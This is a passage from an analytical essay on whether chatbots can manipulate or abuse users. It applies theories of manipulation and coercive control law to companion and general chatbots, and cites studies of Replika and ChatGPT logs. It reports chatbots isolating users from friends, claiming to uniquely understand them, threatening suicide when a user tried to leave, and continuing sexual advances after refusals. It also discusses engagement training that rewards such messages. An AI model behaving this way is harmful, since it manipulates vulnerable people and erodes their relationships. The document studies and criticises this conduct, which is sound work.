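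Pepp and colleagues illustrate the condition with an imaginary engineer at Instagram. She builds an algorithm to suggest videos that will interest people, and it measures interest by how long they watch. After some training, it shows all sorts of Americans extreme right-wing propaganda alongside advertisements for guns. Some viewers like the videos and others find them repulsive, but both groups keep watching. The engineer never intended or expected this, but the algorithm shows the videos partly because they get people to watch more than they would have rationally chosen to. They conclude that the algorithm itself manipulates the viewers.

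This account explains a good deal, but its condition still counts some innocent behaviour as manipulation. People smile at clerks partly because it works, even though a smile doesn't give the clerk a reason to help. A baby's cry presumably evolved because parents find it unbearable, and it also bypasses their deliberation. If we don't want to call these cases manipulation, we need some further idea of which influences are objectionable.

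The condition also makes manipulation depend on a model's history. Suppose one company trains a model on user feedback until it tells lonely people that only it understands them. Another company, which has no contact with those users, trains a model to imitate the first company's transcripts. Ruth could receive the same sentence from either model. The imitation still seems to meet the condition, because the sentence became common in the original transcripts because it worked on people. If the second model had learned the sentence from love letters instead, it would no longer meet the condition, although the effect on Ruth would be the same. This will seem odd to someone who cares mainly about protecting Ruth, but natural to someone who wants to know whether a product has adapted to exploit her.

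### Indifference to reasons

Michael Klenk also argues that manipulation doesn't require an intention, but he does so by criticising a theory that makes intention central, Robert Noggle's. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Noggle collects very different cases of manipulation and asks what they have in common. In one, B. F. Skinner's students supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. Noggle concludes that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of what the manipulator himself thinks they should be. A clear example is a husband who makes his wife feel guilty about something he knows was not her fault.

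In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk objects that many manipulators don't intend to impair anyone's beliefs, emotions or reasoning. In his example, Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself." Mark wants her to eat the lunch, and he isn't trying to give her a faulty belief or an unsuitable emotion. Similarly, a school cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it is trying to improve their diet, and any bad reasoning that results is a side effect. Klenk concludes that we should look for what manipulators fail to do.

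On Klenk's indifference view, manipulators fail to choose their means of influence in order to reveal reasons. An honest adviser tells you about a house's cracked foundations because they are a reason not to buy it. A manipulator uses whatever will work, which may happen to be a good reason, as with Gorin's politician, but that isn't why the manipulator uses it. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024) extends this view to technology by treating purpose as function. The function of a video site's "watch next" feature is to keep people watching, and it doesn't choose videos in order to reveal reasons to watch them. This can be true even if neither the designers nor the machine intended the result.

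Noggle has since revised his theory to deal with cases of pressure such as Mark's. According to the Stanford entry, his 2025 "mistake account" treats manipulation as influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake. When the manipulator uses pressure, the mistake is acting against one's own better judgement. This fits a parent who buys the sweets after ten minutes of whining, but it is less convincing for Carola. If she reasonably judges that it is worth putting up with a bad lunch to keep her husband from hurting himself, she makes no mistake, but he is still manipulating her.

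Klenk's view easily accounts for Mark's case, but it has its own difficulty with harmless influence. A father may sing his daughter a lullaby purely because it sends her to sleep, though it doesn't reveal any reason to sleep. If this makes him a manipulator, calling someone a manipulator is no longer much of a criticism.

This difficulty is serious for chatbots, and Klenk acknowledges the risk of classifying too many generative AI systems as manipulative. If a developer trains a model entirely on what people like, the model tells Ruth the time of her train because users liked similar answers. One could call that indifference to reasons. But people like correct train times because they are correct, so their correctness helps explain why the model gives them. People can also like a falsehood because it comforts them. The view must distinguish these cases to avoid condemning everything the model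 writes.

Klenk suggests comparing the influence someone chose with the influence they would have chosen if they had aimed to reveal reasons. For the train time, the two are the same. For Ruth, a reply meant to reveal reasons might ask what the quarrel was about, or point out that she has heard from only one of the two friends. It would be unlikely to claim to see all of her. The test is useful but doesn't quite match the definition, because Gorin's politician passes it by giving the same speech an honest colleague would give.

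An earlier chapter by Klenk, *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, starts from the manipulated person. It defends the view that an injustice explains that person's behaviour, and that an injustice need not involve anyone's intentions. A mere tool could therefore manipulate someone, but we would have to know what users are owed before we could tell whether a chatbot had manipulated them.

### Manipulation as a cluster of features

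Cohen doubts that any definition of manipulation will work. He shows how varied manipulation is by describing an ordinary morning with an alarm clock set ten minutes fast, toothpaste whitened to look as if it cleans better, a news broadcast with a hidden agenda, and a cheerful greeting for a grouchy landlord. If all of these are manipulation, it is hard to see what single feature they share.

In his view, which the Stanford entry sets out, manipulation is a cluster concept. A clear case has many typical features, and other cases resemble it to varying degrees. The features include intending to operate someone like a mechanism, getting into the person's head, exploiting psychological weaknesses, lacking transparency, having unwanted effects, and departing from what people would expect in the situation. Intention counts towards calling something manipulation, but its absence doesn't rule manipulation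 out.

Ruth's message has several of these features. It plays on her loneliness after a quarrel, and she can't see why the system produced it. If she was planning to make peace, its effect is also unwanted. People wouldn't expect such a message from a general assistant, though they might from a companion chatbot advertised as devoted to its users. If she had asked for a jealous character, most of the resemblance would disappear.

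The account fits the way people argue about such cases, but it is little help when they disagree. A critic can point to Ruth's vulnerability and a defender to the missing intention, and Cohen offers no formula for weighing the two. He also denies that manipulation is typically bad, and he counts many small kindnesses as manipulation, such as calming a nervous guest to get a conversation going.

### What each account needs to know about the chatbot

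The table applies these accounts to Ruth's message, assuming she had not asked for a role-play and was about to make peace with her friends.

| Account | What one needs to know | Verdict on the message |
|---|---|---|
| Baron | Whether the chatbot aims to get Ruth to do something, and is reckless about how | Not manipulation by the chatbot unless it has aims |
| Manne | Whether anything in the chatbot plays the part of Joan's unconscious aim | The same, though the aim can be hidden |
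| Noggle's 1996 theory | Whether the chatbot is trying to give Ruth a belief or feeling that it takes to be faulty | Very unlikely to be manipulation |
| Barnhill and Wood | Nothing about its workings, only how the message affects Ruth | Manipulation if it distorts her decision |
| Pepp and colleagues | Why the chatbot produces messages of this kind | Manipulation if they occur partly because they get around users' judgement |
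| Klenk | What the replies are for, and whether revealing reasons helps to explain them | Manipulation if the message serves to hold her attention and revealing reasons plays no part |
| Cohen | How many of the typical features are present, and how strongly | Fairly close to a clear case, even without intention |

A reader who has only the conversation can apply the accounts of Barnhill and Wood, and can partly apply Cohen's. Most of the others require information that only the developer can easily get, such as which replies the company rewarded in training. The clinicians have seen messages and sometimes patients, which is enough to judge that an influence is bad for someone. Judging whether it is manipulation in Pepp and colleagues' sense requires records that no clinician has seen.

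### When training on user feedback supplies the missing explanation

Training could satisfy their condition. Suppose a model sometimes answers people in Ruth's position by asking what happened with their friends, and sometimes by telling them that only it understands them. The company records which users are still writing half an hour later and adjusts the model to make the replies that kept them writing more likely. If lonely people stay longer after being told that nobody else understands them, the model will produce that message more often. Ruth would then receive it partly because it kept other people in the chat.

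The size of the effect matters because the condition requires only that the influence explain the message in part. Suppose the model produced such a message in one of every thousand conversations about friends before this training, and in one of every hundred afterwards. About nine of every ten such messages would not have occurred without the training. If the rate had instead risen from ten in a thousand to eleven, the training would account for only about one in eleven messages. Experimenters can measure this by comparing copies of a model with and without the training, but nobody can determine it from one conversation.

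The kind of feedback also matters. An engagement signal records that people stayed, perhaps longer than they would have chosen on reflection, much as in the Instagram example. A thumbs-up records only that someone liked the reply. If users reward a message because it comforts them, the chatbot produces it because it is comforting, and comfort does not always bypass judgement. A widow who hears that her grief is normal may think more clearly afterwards. The condition would be met if ratings rewarded the message for something like flattery that people accept without checking. This probably happens often, since raters prefer conclusions that suit them, but someone would have to show it for the message in question.

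ChatGPT, for example, invited Austin Gordon to keep coming back. Under Pepp and colleagues' condition, whether this was friendly or self-serving depends on whether the model produces such invitations because they bring people back against their better judgement. If it produces them only because kind people often end letters that way, the condition isn't met.

A line that a model has learned from fiction will often fail the condition. Novels are full of possessive lovers who claim to be the only one who understands, and a model can reproduce such claims after pre-training alone. It then produces the line because novelists have written it many times, not because of how it affects users. A message also fails the condition if Ruth has asked the chatbot to play a jealous lover, since her request explains why the chatbot sent it.

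These origins can combine. A line may come from a novel and become common because of user feedback. A company may also find the line in testing and keep it because removing it would make people log off sooner. In that case, the line's effect on users helps explain why Ruth still receives it. If the line stayed only because nobody checked, it looks more like an oversight, though the company may have been careless not to check.

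### Whether language models have intentions

So far the replies have rejected the premise that manipulation requires an aim. One can also question the premise that language models have no aims. We can predict a chess program's moves by asking what would win the game, even though the program only performs arithmetic. So the common argument that a model has no aims because it only predicts the next token doesn't prove much. Whether a model has aims depends on whether anything in its behaviour plays the part that an intention plays in a person's.

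*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) takes this functional approach, proposing that a system is manipulative if it acts as if it were intentionally and covertly pursuing an incentive to change a person. The words "as if" avoid the question of whether the system has a mind, but the definition is hard to apply because almost any behaviour looks purposeful to someone who expects it to. Ruth's message fits a jealous machine very well, but it also fits a machine completing a familiar kind of sentence.

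*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) offers a more precise test. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if bringing it about is part of why the agent acts as it does. This is the case if, were the outcome guaranteed anyway, some other action would serve the agent at least as well. If the flatmate stops sending his messages as soon as Ruth's friends move to Australia, that shows he was sending them to separate her from her friends.

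To see how the test works for a machine, suppose a system gains ten points if Ruth stays in the chat and one point for being frank. The message about her friends will keep her there and earn ten points, while a frank reply will send her off to telephone them and earn one, so the system sends the message. If she would stay whatever it said, the message would still earn ten points but the frank reply would earn eleven, so the system would send that instead. By this definition, it sent the message in order to keep her. If it would have sent the same message in both situations, keeping her would not have been the reason.

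This lets researchers investigate the question, for example by changing the details of a scenario and seeing whether the replies change. Doing so is still difficult, because a deployed model isn't visibly adding up points and researchers have to infer what it is pursuing from what it does. Its replies may also change simply because the new details suggest a different sort of story. And the test sets a low bar for intention. A thermostat would pass a crude version, because it leaves the boiler off when the sun is already keeping the room warm. Passing may be enough for a chatbot to meet a functional definition of manipulation, but it gives us no reason to resent the chatbot as we would resent the flatmate.

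In *Role Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) instead suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character, or rather as keeping several possible characters open at once. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object and sticks to it. A model can reply that it has thought of an object without having settled on one, and regenerating its final answer may produce a different object that also fits all the earlier replies.

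On this view, the message Ruth received may not express any lasting aim. Another run might have produced a cheerful suggestion that she ring her friends in the morning. The possessive speaker would then be a character the chatbot played in one reply, much as an actor can play Iago without wanting to ruin anybody. Unlike a theatre audience, however, Ruth may not recognise the performance and may take the message as advice. Shanahan and his co-authors accept that a chatbot playing a dangerous part can do real harm.

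The role-play view is most persuasive when the character changes easily from one run to the next. If a model produced the possessive message in ninety runs out of a hundred, and adapted it to whichever friend Ruth mentioned, saying that it was only playing a part would not explain such a stable tendency. A system that pursues a goal through many steps and changes its plan when blocked also provides much stronger evidence of functional intentions than a single sentence to a lonely user does.

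Recent philosophical work has not settled the matter. The March 2026 revision of the Stanford entry lists several possible positions on whether systems like these manipulate. One can drop the requirement of intention, or keep it and say that they do not manipulate. One can also say that they manipulate in a looser sense, or that their influence is merely "manipulation-like". Other options are to adopt Klenk's indifference account or, relatedly, to trace the manipulation to a designer who did not take enough care to prevent it. The entry places Pepp and colleagues among those who use the word in a looser sense, although their article concludes that algorithms "really can manipulate people".

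This disagreement is partly about words. Cass Sunstein, who proposed a legal right against manipulation in 2025, thinks an approximate definition is good enough for deciding what governments should regulate. Barnhill likewise suggests that in much of applied ethics we can identify the feature of an influence that worries us and ask whether it is objectionable. In Ruth's case, that feature might be the false claim to a special understanding of her, which makes it easier for her to give up on her friends. Telling a lonely person this seems bad whichever theory of manipulation is correct. The word still matters when we assign blame, because people usually take "manipulation" to mean that somebody had a plan.

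### Taking the intention from somewhere else

The legal scholar Joshua Krook proposes dealing with the missing intention in another way, by imputing it, which means treating someone or something as having an intention on the basis of other facts. Krook would look to what the designers intended, what the product is for, or what effects were foreseeable. A company could then no longer escape the charge of manipulation by pointing out that its model has no mind. EU law goes some way in this direction by covering certain manipulative AI practices that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour.

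The designers' intentions are the most natural ones to consider. Where they wanted the influence, we hardly need to impute an intention, but often they did not want it. Pepp and colleagues' engineer, for example, was trying to show people videos that interested them. Klenk quotes Sean Parker, Facebook's former president, as saying that the company knew it was creating a product to "exploit a vulnerability in human psychology", but considers the connection between such an intention and the influence on any particular user tenuous. A chatbot's reply is even further removed from its designers' intentions, because no designer wrote it or saw it before Ruth did.

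A product's purpose is easier to establish, since companies advertise it, but it is usually too general to show whether a particular reply is manipulative. A companion chatbot is meant to provide company, which it can do without turning a user against her friends. A general assistant is meant for almost anything. We could look for the real purpose behind the advertised one, such as keeping people on the app, but most businesses want their customers to return. A waiter who says he hopes to see you again isn't necessarily manipulating you.

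Counting foreseeable effects as intended would cover many more cases, but it would be misleading. A dentist foresees that an injection will hurt but doesn't intend the pain. Someone who foresees a harm and carries on regardless may be reckless or negligent, and either can be a serious fault. But Baron requires an aim as well as recklessness, and calling foresight "intent" attributes a plan to the company that it may never have had.

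It is also unclear how specific the foresight has to be. A company whose chatbot answers personal messages on a large scale can foresee that some replies will be harmful, just as a postal service can foresee that it will deliver some cruel letters. If this were enough for intent, every large chatbot company would intend nearly everything its chatbot says. If intent instead requires the company to have foreseen the particular kind of harmful message, companies that test their models carefully will be the easiest to accuse, and others will have a reason not to test. A rule that also covers what a company should have found out would remove that reason, but it would be a rule about negligence rather than intent.

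Pepp and colleagues avoid this difficulty by separating the manipulator from those responsible for it. In their view, the algorithm manipulates, and the company must take appropriate precautions before releasing it. We can then ask whether the company tested for messages like Ruth's, and what it did when it found them, without claiming that anyone wanted her to lose her friends.

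## Whether abuse requires an abuser

A man at a bus stop who invents a sick child to get ten pounds from a stranger has manipulated her, but few people would say he had abused her. Abuse is a pattern, and it normally happens within a relationship in which one person has power over the other, such as through money, physical strength or a parent's authority. It can happen without any trickery, as when a woman tells her elderly mother every day that she is a burden.

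A chatbot could therefore be manipulative without being abusive, or the reverse. Deciding whether it is abusive again raises the problem of missing intentions, and also the question of what power a program could have over its user.

### Coercive control

The sociologist Evan Stark argued in *Coercive Control* (2007) that abuse by a partner is better understood as a crime against liberty than as assault. Police and courts in most countries treat it as a series of separate assaults or threats and judge its seriousness by the harm each one does, an approach Stark criticises in *Re-presenting battered women* (2012). In Stark's theory, as Elezaj (2021) summarises it, abusive men combine repeated physical abuse with intimidation, isolation and control. What they prevent women from doing for themselves matters more in this theory than what they do to them.

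*Slowly, Over Time, You Completely Lose Yourself* (Kassing and Collins, 2025) collects written accounts from fifteen Australian women who had lived with coercive control. One of them, Kiera, had a partner who would take her car just before she had to leave, say he would be five minutes, and stay away for hours. She lost more than one job for being late. A single occasion would show only that he was selfish, but he did it repeatedly, and she lost her own income as a result.

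All fifteen women described psychological abuse and eleven described economic manipulation, but only seven described physical or sexual violence. Women's Aid's *What is coercive control?* cites a study of Merseyside police data in which 63% of coercive control cases included reports of physical violence. A chatbot's inability to be physically violent therefore doesn't settle whether it can be abusive.

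Researchers do not agree on how to define coercive control. *The Criminalisation of Coercive Control* (Walklate and Fitz-Gibbon, 2019) cites a review that found 22 ways of defining and measuring it. But the behaviours that researchers and police describe overlap a good deal. They include isolating the victim, making her dependent, undermining her judgement, monitoring her, threatening her, punishing her for leaving, and controlling her money or movements.

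### Definitions with and without intent

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes definitions for researchers who count cases of partner violence. Its guide *Intimate Partner Violence Surveillance* (Breiding, Basile and colleagues, 2015) defines psychological aggression as communication "with the intent to" harm another person mentally or emotionally, or to control them. The guide's definition of gaslighting also requires intent. By these definitions, a chatbot without intentions cannot commit psychological aggression, whatever it tells people.

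The same guide defines stalking by its effect on the victim, as a pattern of unwanted attention that causes fear or concern for someone's safety. It also recommends that surveys use "behaviorally specific measures", meaning questions about particular acts. A woman can say whether her partner has kept her from seeing her sister even if she doesn't know why he did it. So although the CDC's definition refers to intent, a questionnaire based on it may largely count acts and their effects.

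The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, discusses psychological violence without mentioning intent. Its *Overview Intimate Partner Violence* describes it as acts, threats or coercive tactics that traumatise the victim, such as humiliating her or isolating her from friends and family. A chatbot's messages could fit this description if they traumatised the user, though that is a high threshold.

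Breiding and colleagues could not say when psychological aggression becomes abuse. Their expert panel considered defining abuse as a pattern of aggressive acts that has a negative impact on the victim, but could not decide what counts as a pattern or which impacts matter. Someone reading a chatbot transcript faces the same difficulty.

### The offence in England and Wales

Section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 makes controlling or coercive behaviour a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years. The prosecution has to prove four things about the accused, A, and the victim, B:

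1. A repeatedly or continuously behaved towards B in a controlling or coercive way.
2. A and B were "personally connected" at the time.
3. The behaviour had a serious effect on B.
4. A knew or ought to have known that it would have such an effect.

Personal connections include being relatives and having a past or present marriage, engagement or intimate personal relationship. An effect is serious if B fears violence on at least two occasions, or suffers serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupts everyday life. A ought to have known whatever a reasonable person with the same information would have known. A has a defence if he believed he was acting in B's best interests and his behaviour was reasonable in all the circumstances, unless it made B fear violence.

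The section does not require A to have set out to control B, but people summarising it tend to add a purpose. Procedures Online's safeguarding leaflet, *Controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate or family relationship*, calls the offence a "purposeful pattern of behaviour", and solicitor John Veale's *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour* (2018) describes activity intended to make the victim subordinate or dependent. Under the Act, a husband who sincerely thinks he is protecting his wife from bad company can be guilty if a reasonable person would have seen how his behaviour was affecting her.

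A chatbot cannot commit this offence, because A has to be a person. A company is a person in law, but it is hard to see how it could be in an intimate relationship with a user. The fourth element is still useful for thinking about blame. A company may hold the transcripts of every conversation, far more information than most husbands have, but perhaps nobody has read them. We can ask what a reasonable person with those transcripts would have known about the conversations' effect on users, even if the chatbot itself knows nothing.

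The definitions therefore differ on whether abuse requires an abuser. The CDC's definition requires someone with a harmful or controlling aim, and the English offence requires someone who knew, or ought to have known, the effect of their behaviour. The National Institute of Justice's wording requires neither.

### Is there a relationship to abuse?

The CDC guide defines an intimate partner as "a person" with whom one has a close relationship, which excludes chatbots. But a relationship need not have all the features the guide lists, such as emotional connection, regular contact and identity as a couple, and some users would recognise several of them in their interactions with a chatbot.

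Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, apply a test from relationship research, which says that two people in a close relationship influence each other strongly, often, in many ways and over a long time. Conversations with a chatbot can be frequent and varied, and some people keep them up for years. But the influence is uneven, because a chatbot can change someone's mood and habits, while the user can change only what the chatbot writes.

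The inequality between a user and a chatbot differs from the one in an abusive marriage. Presumably only the user can be hurt, yet the user can also rewrite the chatbot's personality or delete it. The company has a different sort of power, since it decides what the chatbot remembers, how it behaves and what it costs.

### The elements applied to a companion chatbot

Most of the examples come from two studies. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed sixteen people who were 18 to 25 when they began romances with chatbots, and thirteen of them also shared parts of their chat histories. Some used companion apps and others general assistants such as ChatGPT. Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, analysed 582 posts about mental health from a Reddit forum for users of Replika, which the company Luka makes.

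**Isolation.** A chatbot can speak against the people in a user's life, as several of the lawsuits allege ChatGPT did. One woman told her chatbot companion that her parents disapproved of her going to a concert. It replied that they might not understand how much the concert meant to her, and that it would stay by her side even if other people did not understand her. Another woman's companion acted so jealous when she mentioned her boyfriend that she started calling him her "boy best friend". Similarly, Sophia, a woman in Kassing and Collins's study, gradually stopped arranging to see her friends because it was tiring to keep justifying them to her partner. Some partners in that study also took women's cars or made them move to another town, which a chatbot cannot do.

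Text alone can create emotional dependence, though not the kind that comes from sharing a home or a bank account. Every morning, one companion repeatedly asked its user whether she really loved him. Laestadius and colleagues found that some users felt responsible for Replika's needs. One felt guilty about neglecting it and imagined it sitting by the phone. The researchers call this "role-taking", a term from research on people who put a partner's needs before their own.

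**Undermining judgement.** Some chatbots belittled their users. One told a woman that she looked like an idiot and was overreacting, and a Replika user complained that the chatbot was trying to "gaslight" them into thinking they had anxiety or depression. Others praised their users. When a woman said that she gave up easily, her companion told her that backing away from difficulty was very smart, and she came to trust it more and consult it more often. A chatbot may therefore get users to rely on its judgement by praising theirs, whereas a controlling husband usually does this by attacking his wife's.

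**Monitoring.** When the woman with the jealous companion visited her boyfriend, she received notifications asking where she was and why she was with someone else. A controlling partner might ask the same questions and then check a tracker he had installed on her phone. A chatbot can produce the questions, but it cannot check her answers unless the company gives it access to her location or other data.

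**Threats.** When a Character.AI user tried to break up with her companion, it replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." Breiding and colleagues list threats to harm oneself as a form of coercive control, and one of the Australian women had a partner who made such threats whenever she disagreed with him. Laestadius and colleagues point out that a chatbot's threat is empty because it has no body to harm. The Character.AI user knew the chatbot was not a real person, but the message frightened her enough to put her off AI relationships. Somebody had based the character on a mentally ill man in a novel she had not read, so the persona alone may explain the threat, without any training to keep users talking.

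**Punishment for leaving.** One Replika "began to cry" when its user explained that they were going to delete it. Punishment can also be part of the product's design. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) describes Replika as having game-like features that penalise absence. In Chen and Hiniker's study, a woman's AI boyfriend would angrily block her after arguments. Winning him back used up her free messages for the day, and she had to pay the company for more.

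**Control of money and movement.** A chatbot cannot lock a door or take someone's wages. It can try to sell things, and *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) reports that Replika encouraged users to buy virtual outfits and paid upgrades. This may be manipulative selling, but it is very different from losing access to one's own salary, as some women in Kassing and Collins's study did. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants was happy to pay 40 dollars because his companion helped his mental health.

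Companies can also do things to users that have no close counterpart between partners. Users reported that Luka moved many of Replika's free features into a paid subscription in late 2020. Some who could not afford it described losing a friend, and a few mentioned self-harm. In 2023, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*, the company removed erotic role play after facing a ban from the Italian data protection authority, and users mourned companions whose personalities seemed to change overnight. *AI Gossip* (2025) adds that the company partly restored the feature for paying users after an outcry.

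A controlling man may withdraw affection to make his girlfriend obey him. In 2023, Luka changed a product for all its users at once under pressure from a regulator, and there is no sign that it was trying to make any of them obey. It may still have treated them badly. *Alignment Is Not Enough* argues that companies should get users' consent before altering a companion and help them through the change. Those are duties for a company, and a chatbot could not carry them out.

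### Whether it matters that the user can leave

Someone who dislikes a chatbot can close the app or delete it, and the chatbot cannot then come to their home. Leaving an abusive man is much harder, according to research summarised in Australia's National Domestic and Family Violence Bench Book, a guide for judges. Many women feared that separation would provoke violence, and some found that the abuse escalated when they tried to go. Others lacked the money to leave because their partner controlled it. Surviving Economic Abuse's *Controlling or coercive behaviour legislation* explains that campaigners pressed for the English offence to cover behaviour after separation because leaving may not end the abuse.

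Another part of this objection is that a chatbot gains nothing from keeping a user. This is probably true, but the English offence does not require gain, and we would call a man abusive for belittling his wife even if we could not tell what he got from it. The company does have something to gain. According to Smith and colleagues, Microsoft judged its companion chatbot XiaoIce partly by the average number of turns in a conversation, which rose from five in the first version to 23 in the sixth.

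However, an incentive does not explain any particular message. Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions are designed to keep their users, but interviews and selected chat excerpts cannot show what the designers intended. The blocked messages that led to a paywall are suggestive, but a company might have set a daily limit for everyone without thinking about quarrels.

There is better evidence that leaving a chatbot can be hard even when nothing physical prevents it. A user of the companion app Kindroid told Chen and Hiniker that he wanted to quit but went back because the characters' faces moved so realistically when they talked. Some Replika users worried that deleting their chatbot would be a kind of killing. Laestadius and colleagues note that emotional dependence between people also typically involves staying in a distressing relationship with no real barrier to leaving.

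This does not make the user a captive, since people also find it painful to leave partners who have treated them well. For Stark, the central wrong is the victim's loss of freedom to run her own life, which is hard to find in these accounts. The woman who renamed her boyfriend to placate her chatbot companion still went to visit him. It would be closer to coercive control if someone gave up her job or stopped seeing her friends because the chatbot kept objecting.

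Psychological abuse is a better fit because it doesn't depend on captivity. If a mother rings her adult daughter every night to tell her she is worthless, we would still call it abuse even if the daughter lives in another city and could block the number. Most people would say the daughter should not have to block the calls to make them stop. Similarly, being able to delete an app reduces the harm its messages can do, but doesn't make the messages acceptable.

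### What users say about it

In the posts that Laestadius and colleagues studied, some users compared Replika to an abusive partner and called it "clingy" and "toxic". Negative experiences appeared in 218 posts and positive ones in 144. We can't infer from these counts how common such experiences were, because the researchers searched for posts containing words such as "depressed", "lonely" and "suicide". The posts date from 2017 to 2021, before today's chatbots.

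Users who describe similar harm often disagree about who is responsible. *Digital Companionship* (2025) reports that about a third of the users in the study had experienced negative consequences. One woman had a disturbing experience during a role-play. She judged the chatbot's conduct to be bad but excused the chatbot, as we might excuse a confused elderly relative, because the conduct was "coming from programming they don't control". Some Replika users blamed the company, Luka, and saw their companions as its victims too. One accused the developers of "lobotomizing" the friends of lonely people.

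For other people, a chatbot is an escape from abuse. New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams* mentions a woman who uses her robot boyfriend to cope with a verbally abusive real one. Reviewers quoted in *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts* praise Replika because they can tell it anything without fear of judgement or retaliation. Kassing and Collins's participants, by contrast, wrote of "walking on eggshells" and being "sick with dread" with their partners.

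Calling needy notifications abuse could make the word less useful to women like these. Laws about people have already had a related problem. The Advocates for Human Rights' *Coercive Control* recommends removing the term "psychological violence" from definitions of domestic violence, because laws containing it have led to the arrest of victims. Under a broad definition, a woman who screams at the husband who controls her may be committing psychological violence, while he can point out that he never raised his voice. The organisation wants laws to target coercive and controlling behaviour instead. People who write about chatbots could also describe specific behaviour. A report that a companion threatened suicide when its user tried to leave is alarming enough without a general term.

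## What studies of real and simulated conversations find

Lawyers choose which messages go into a complaint. To get a fuller picture, researchers have collected large numbers of chatbot conversations, defined the conduct they are looking for, and labelled every message that fits. Many of their labels, such as harassment, manipulation, infidelity and grooming, describe how people treat each other. These studies are therefore the most systematic use of the human comparison so far, but how much they show depends on what the person or program labelling the messages had to infer.

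### The words, the effect or the motive

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected logs from 19 people whose use of chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, had reportedly harmed them psychologically. The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each with a definition and examples. Because there were 391,562 messages, they used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to label them and checked its labels on a sample of 560.

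One code covers messages in which the chatbot claims a unique connection with the user and contrasts itself with other people, as in "Even if no one else listens, I will keep speaking". "You're my everything" does not count because it makes no such contrast. Ruth's message would count because it contrasts what her friends see with what the chatbot sees. ChatGPT's message about Adam Raine's brother would also count, but its repeated "I'm here" messages to Hannah Madden would not.

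A coder can apply this definition from the words alone, without knowing whether Ruth believed the message, whether it changed her plans, or why the model produced it. But Gemini and the human checkers saw only the message and the three before it, so they would have labelled the line the same way if Ruth had asked the model to play a jealous lover fifty messages earlier.

People still disagreed about this code, with three coders unanimous on only 14 of 20 test messages. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.56, which is moderate. Kappa is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The correction matters because two coders who each say "yes" to a random tenth of messages will agree 82% of the time. Gemini flagged all seven messages that most of the coders accepted, but also four that they rejected. If it made mistakes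 at that rate throughout, over a third of the 19,940 messages it flagged would be wrong, though eleven messages are too few for a good estimate.

Other definitions depend on how the user reacted. *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) looked for complaints about Replika in Google Play Store reviews. It defined online sexual harassment as unwanted sexual behaviour that makes someone feel offended, humiliated or intimidated. Coders using this definition don't have to judge Replika's intent, and reviewers have usually said how the behaviour made them feel. Two people who applied the definition to 500 reviews agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.994.

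Manipulation is harder to code. In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Renwen Zhang and colleagues define it as subtly influencing a user's thoughts, feelings or actions, for example by emotional blackmail or by persuading them to buy things in the app. In one of their examples, a user tells Replika they didn't have enough coins to buy it a necklace, and Replika says it wants one. A child might say the same in a shop, so the line looks manipulative only if the coder assumes it is there to sell coins, which a screenshot can't show.

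Some of their other examples would seem unremarkable between people. When a user asked whether to leave work early, Replika said yes, "because you want to spend more time with me!!" Zhang and colleagues count this as control, but most people would take it as flirting if a girlfriend had texted it. Under "disregard", they include a user who said their daughter had been bullied and got a reply about it being Monday. This would be callous from a husband, but a chatbot of that period had more likely lost track of the conversation. The coders applied the labels in much the same way, with a kappa above 0.67 for every category, but they could agree on a label and still assume too much about motive.

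There are also codes for things that would be acceptable from a person. For example, Moore and colleagues code "I love you" as a claim to be sentient. A study's count of labelled messages can therefore include some that would not be wrong if a person had sent them.

### Replika and unwanted advances

Zhang and colleagues extracted text from screenshots that people had posted to a Reddit forum for Replika users over the six years to March 2023, which gave them 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 people. Two researchers coded 2,000 excerpts chosen at random and found harmful conduct in 454 of them, or 22.7%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, coded the rest, which brought the overall figure to 29.3%. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, so GPT-4o probably labeled excerpts harmful more readily than the researchers did, and the researchers' 22.7% is the better estimate.

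False or misleading information was the most common harm, at 18.7% of the harmful excerpts. Sexual misconduct, which includes advances that continued after the user had objected, made up 16.3%. Verbal abuse, such as telling a user "You're a failure," made up 6.4%, control 6.2% and manipulation 3.5%. These last three categories are the closest to clinicians' complaints, and together they account for about 4.7% of all the excerpts.

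Reviews of Replika support the finding about sexual advances. Namvarpour and colleagues started with 154,315 reviews and kept 35,105 that were negative and neither very short nor very long. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment, and human readers accepted 800. In 177 of them, reviewers said the advances continued despite objections. One said Replika tried to have sex "after I said no several times." Another had set Replika to act as a brother so that it wouldn't flirt, but it still did. Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors.

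In this research, the human comparison works best for sexual harassment. Readers can see both the refusal and the next advance, and most people would object to that advance without asking what the sender wanted. Some reviewers may have left out things they had said earlier, but an advance after a clear "no" would normally be wrong even if they had been flirting.

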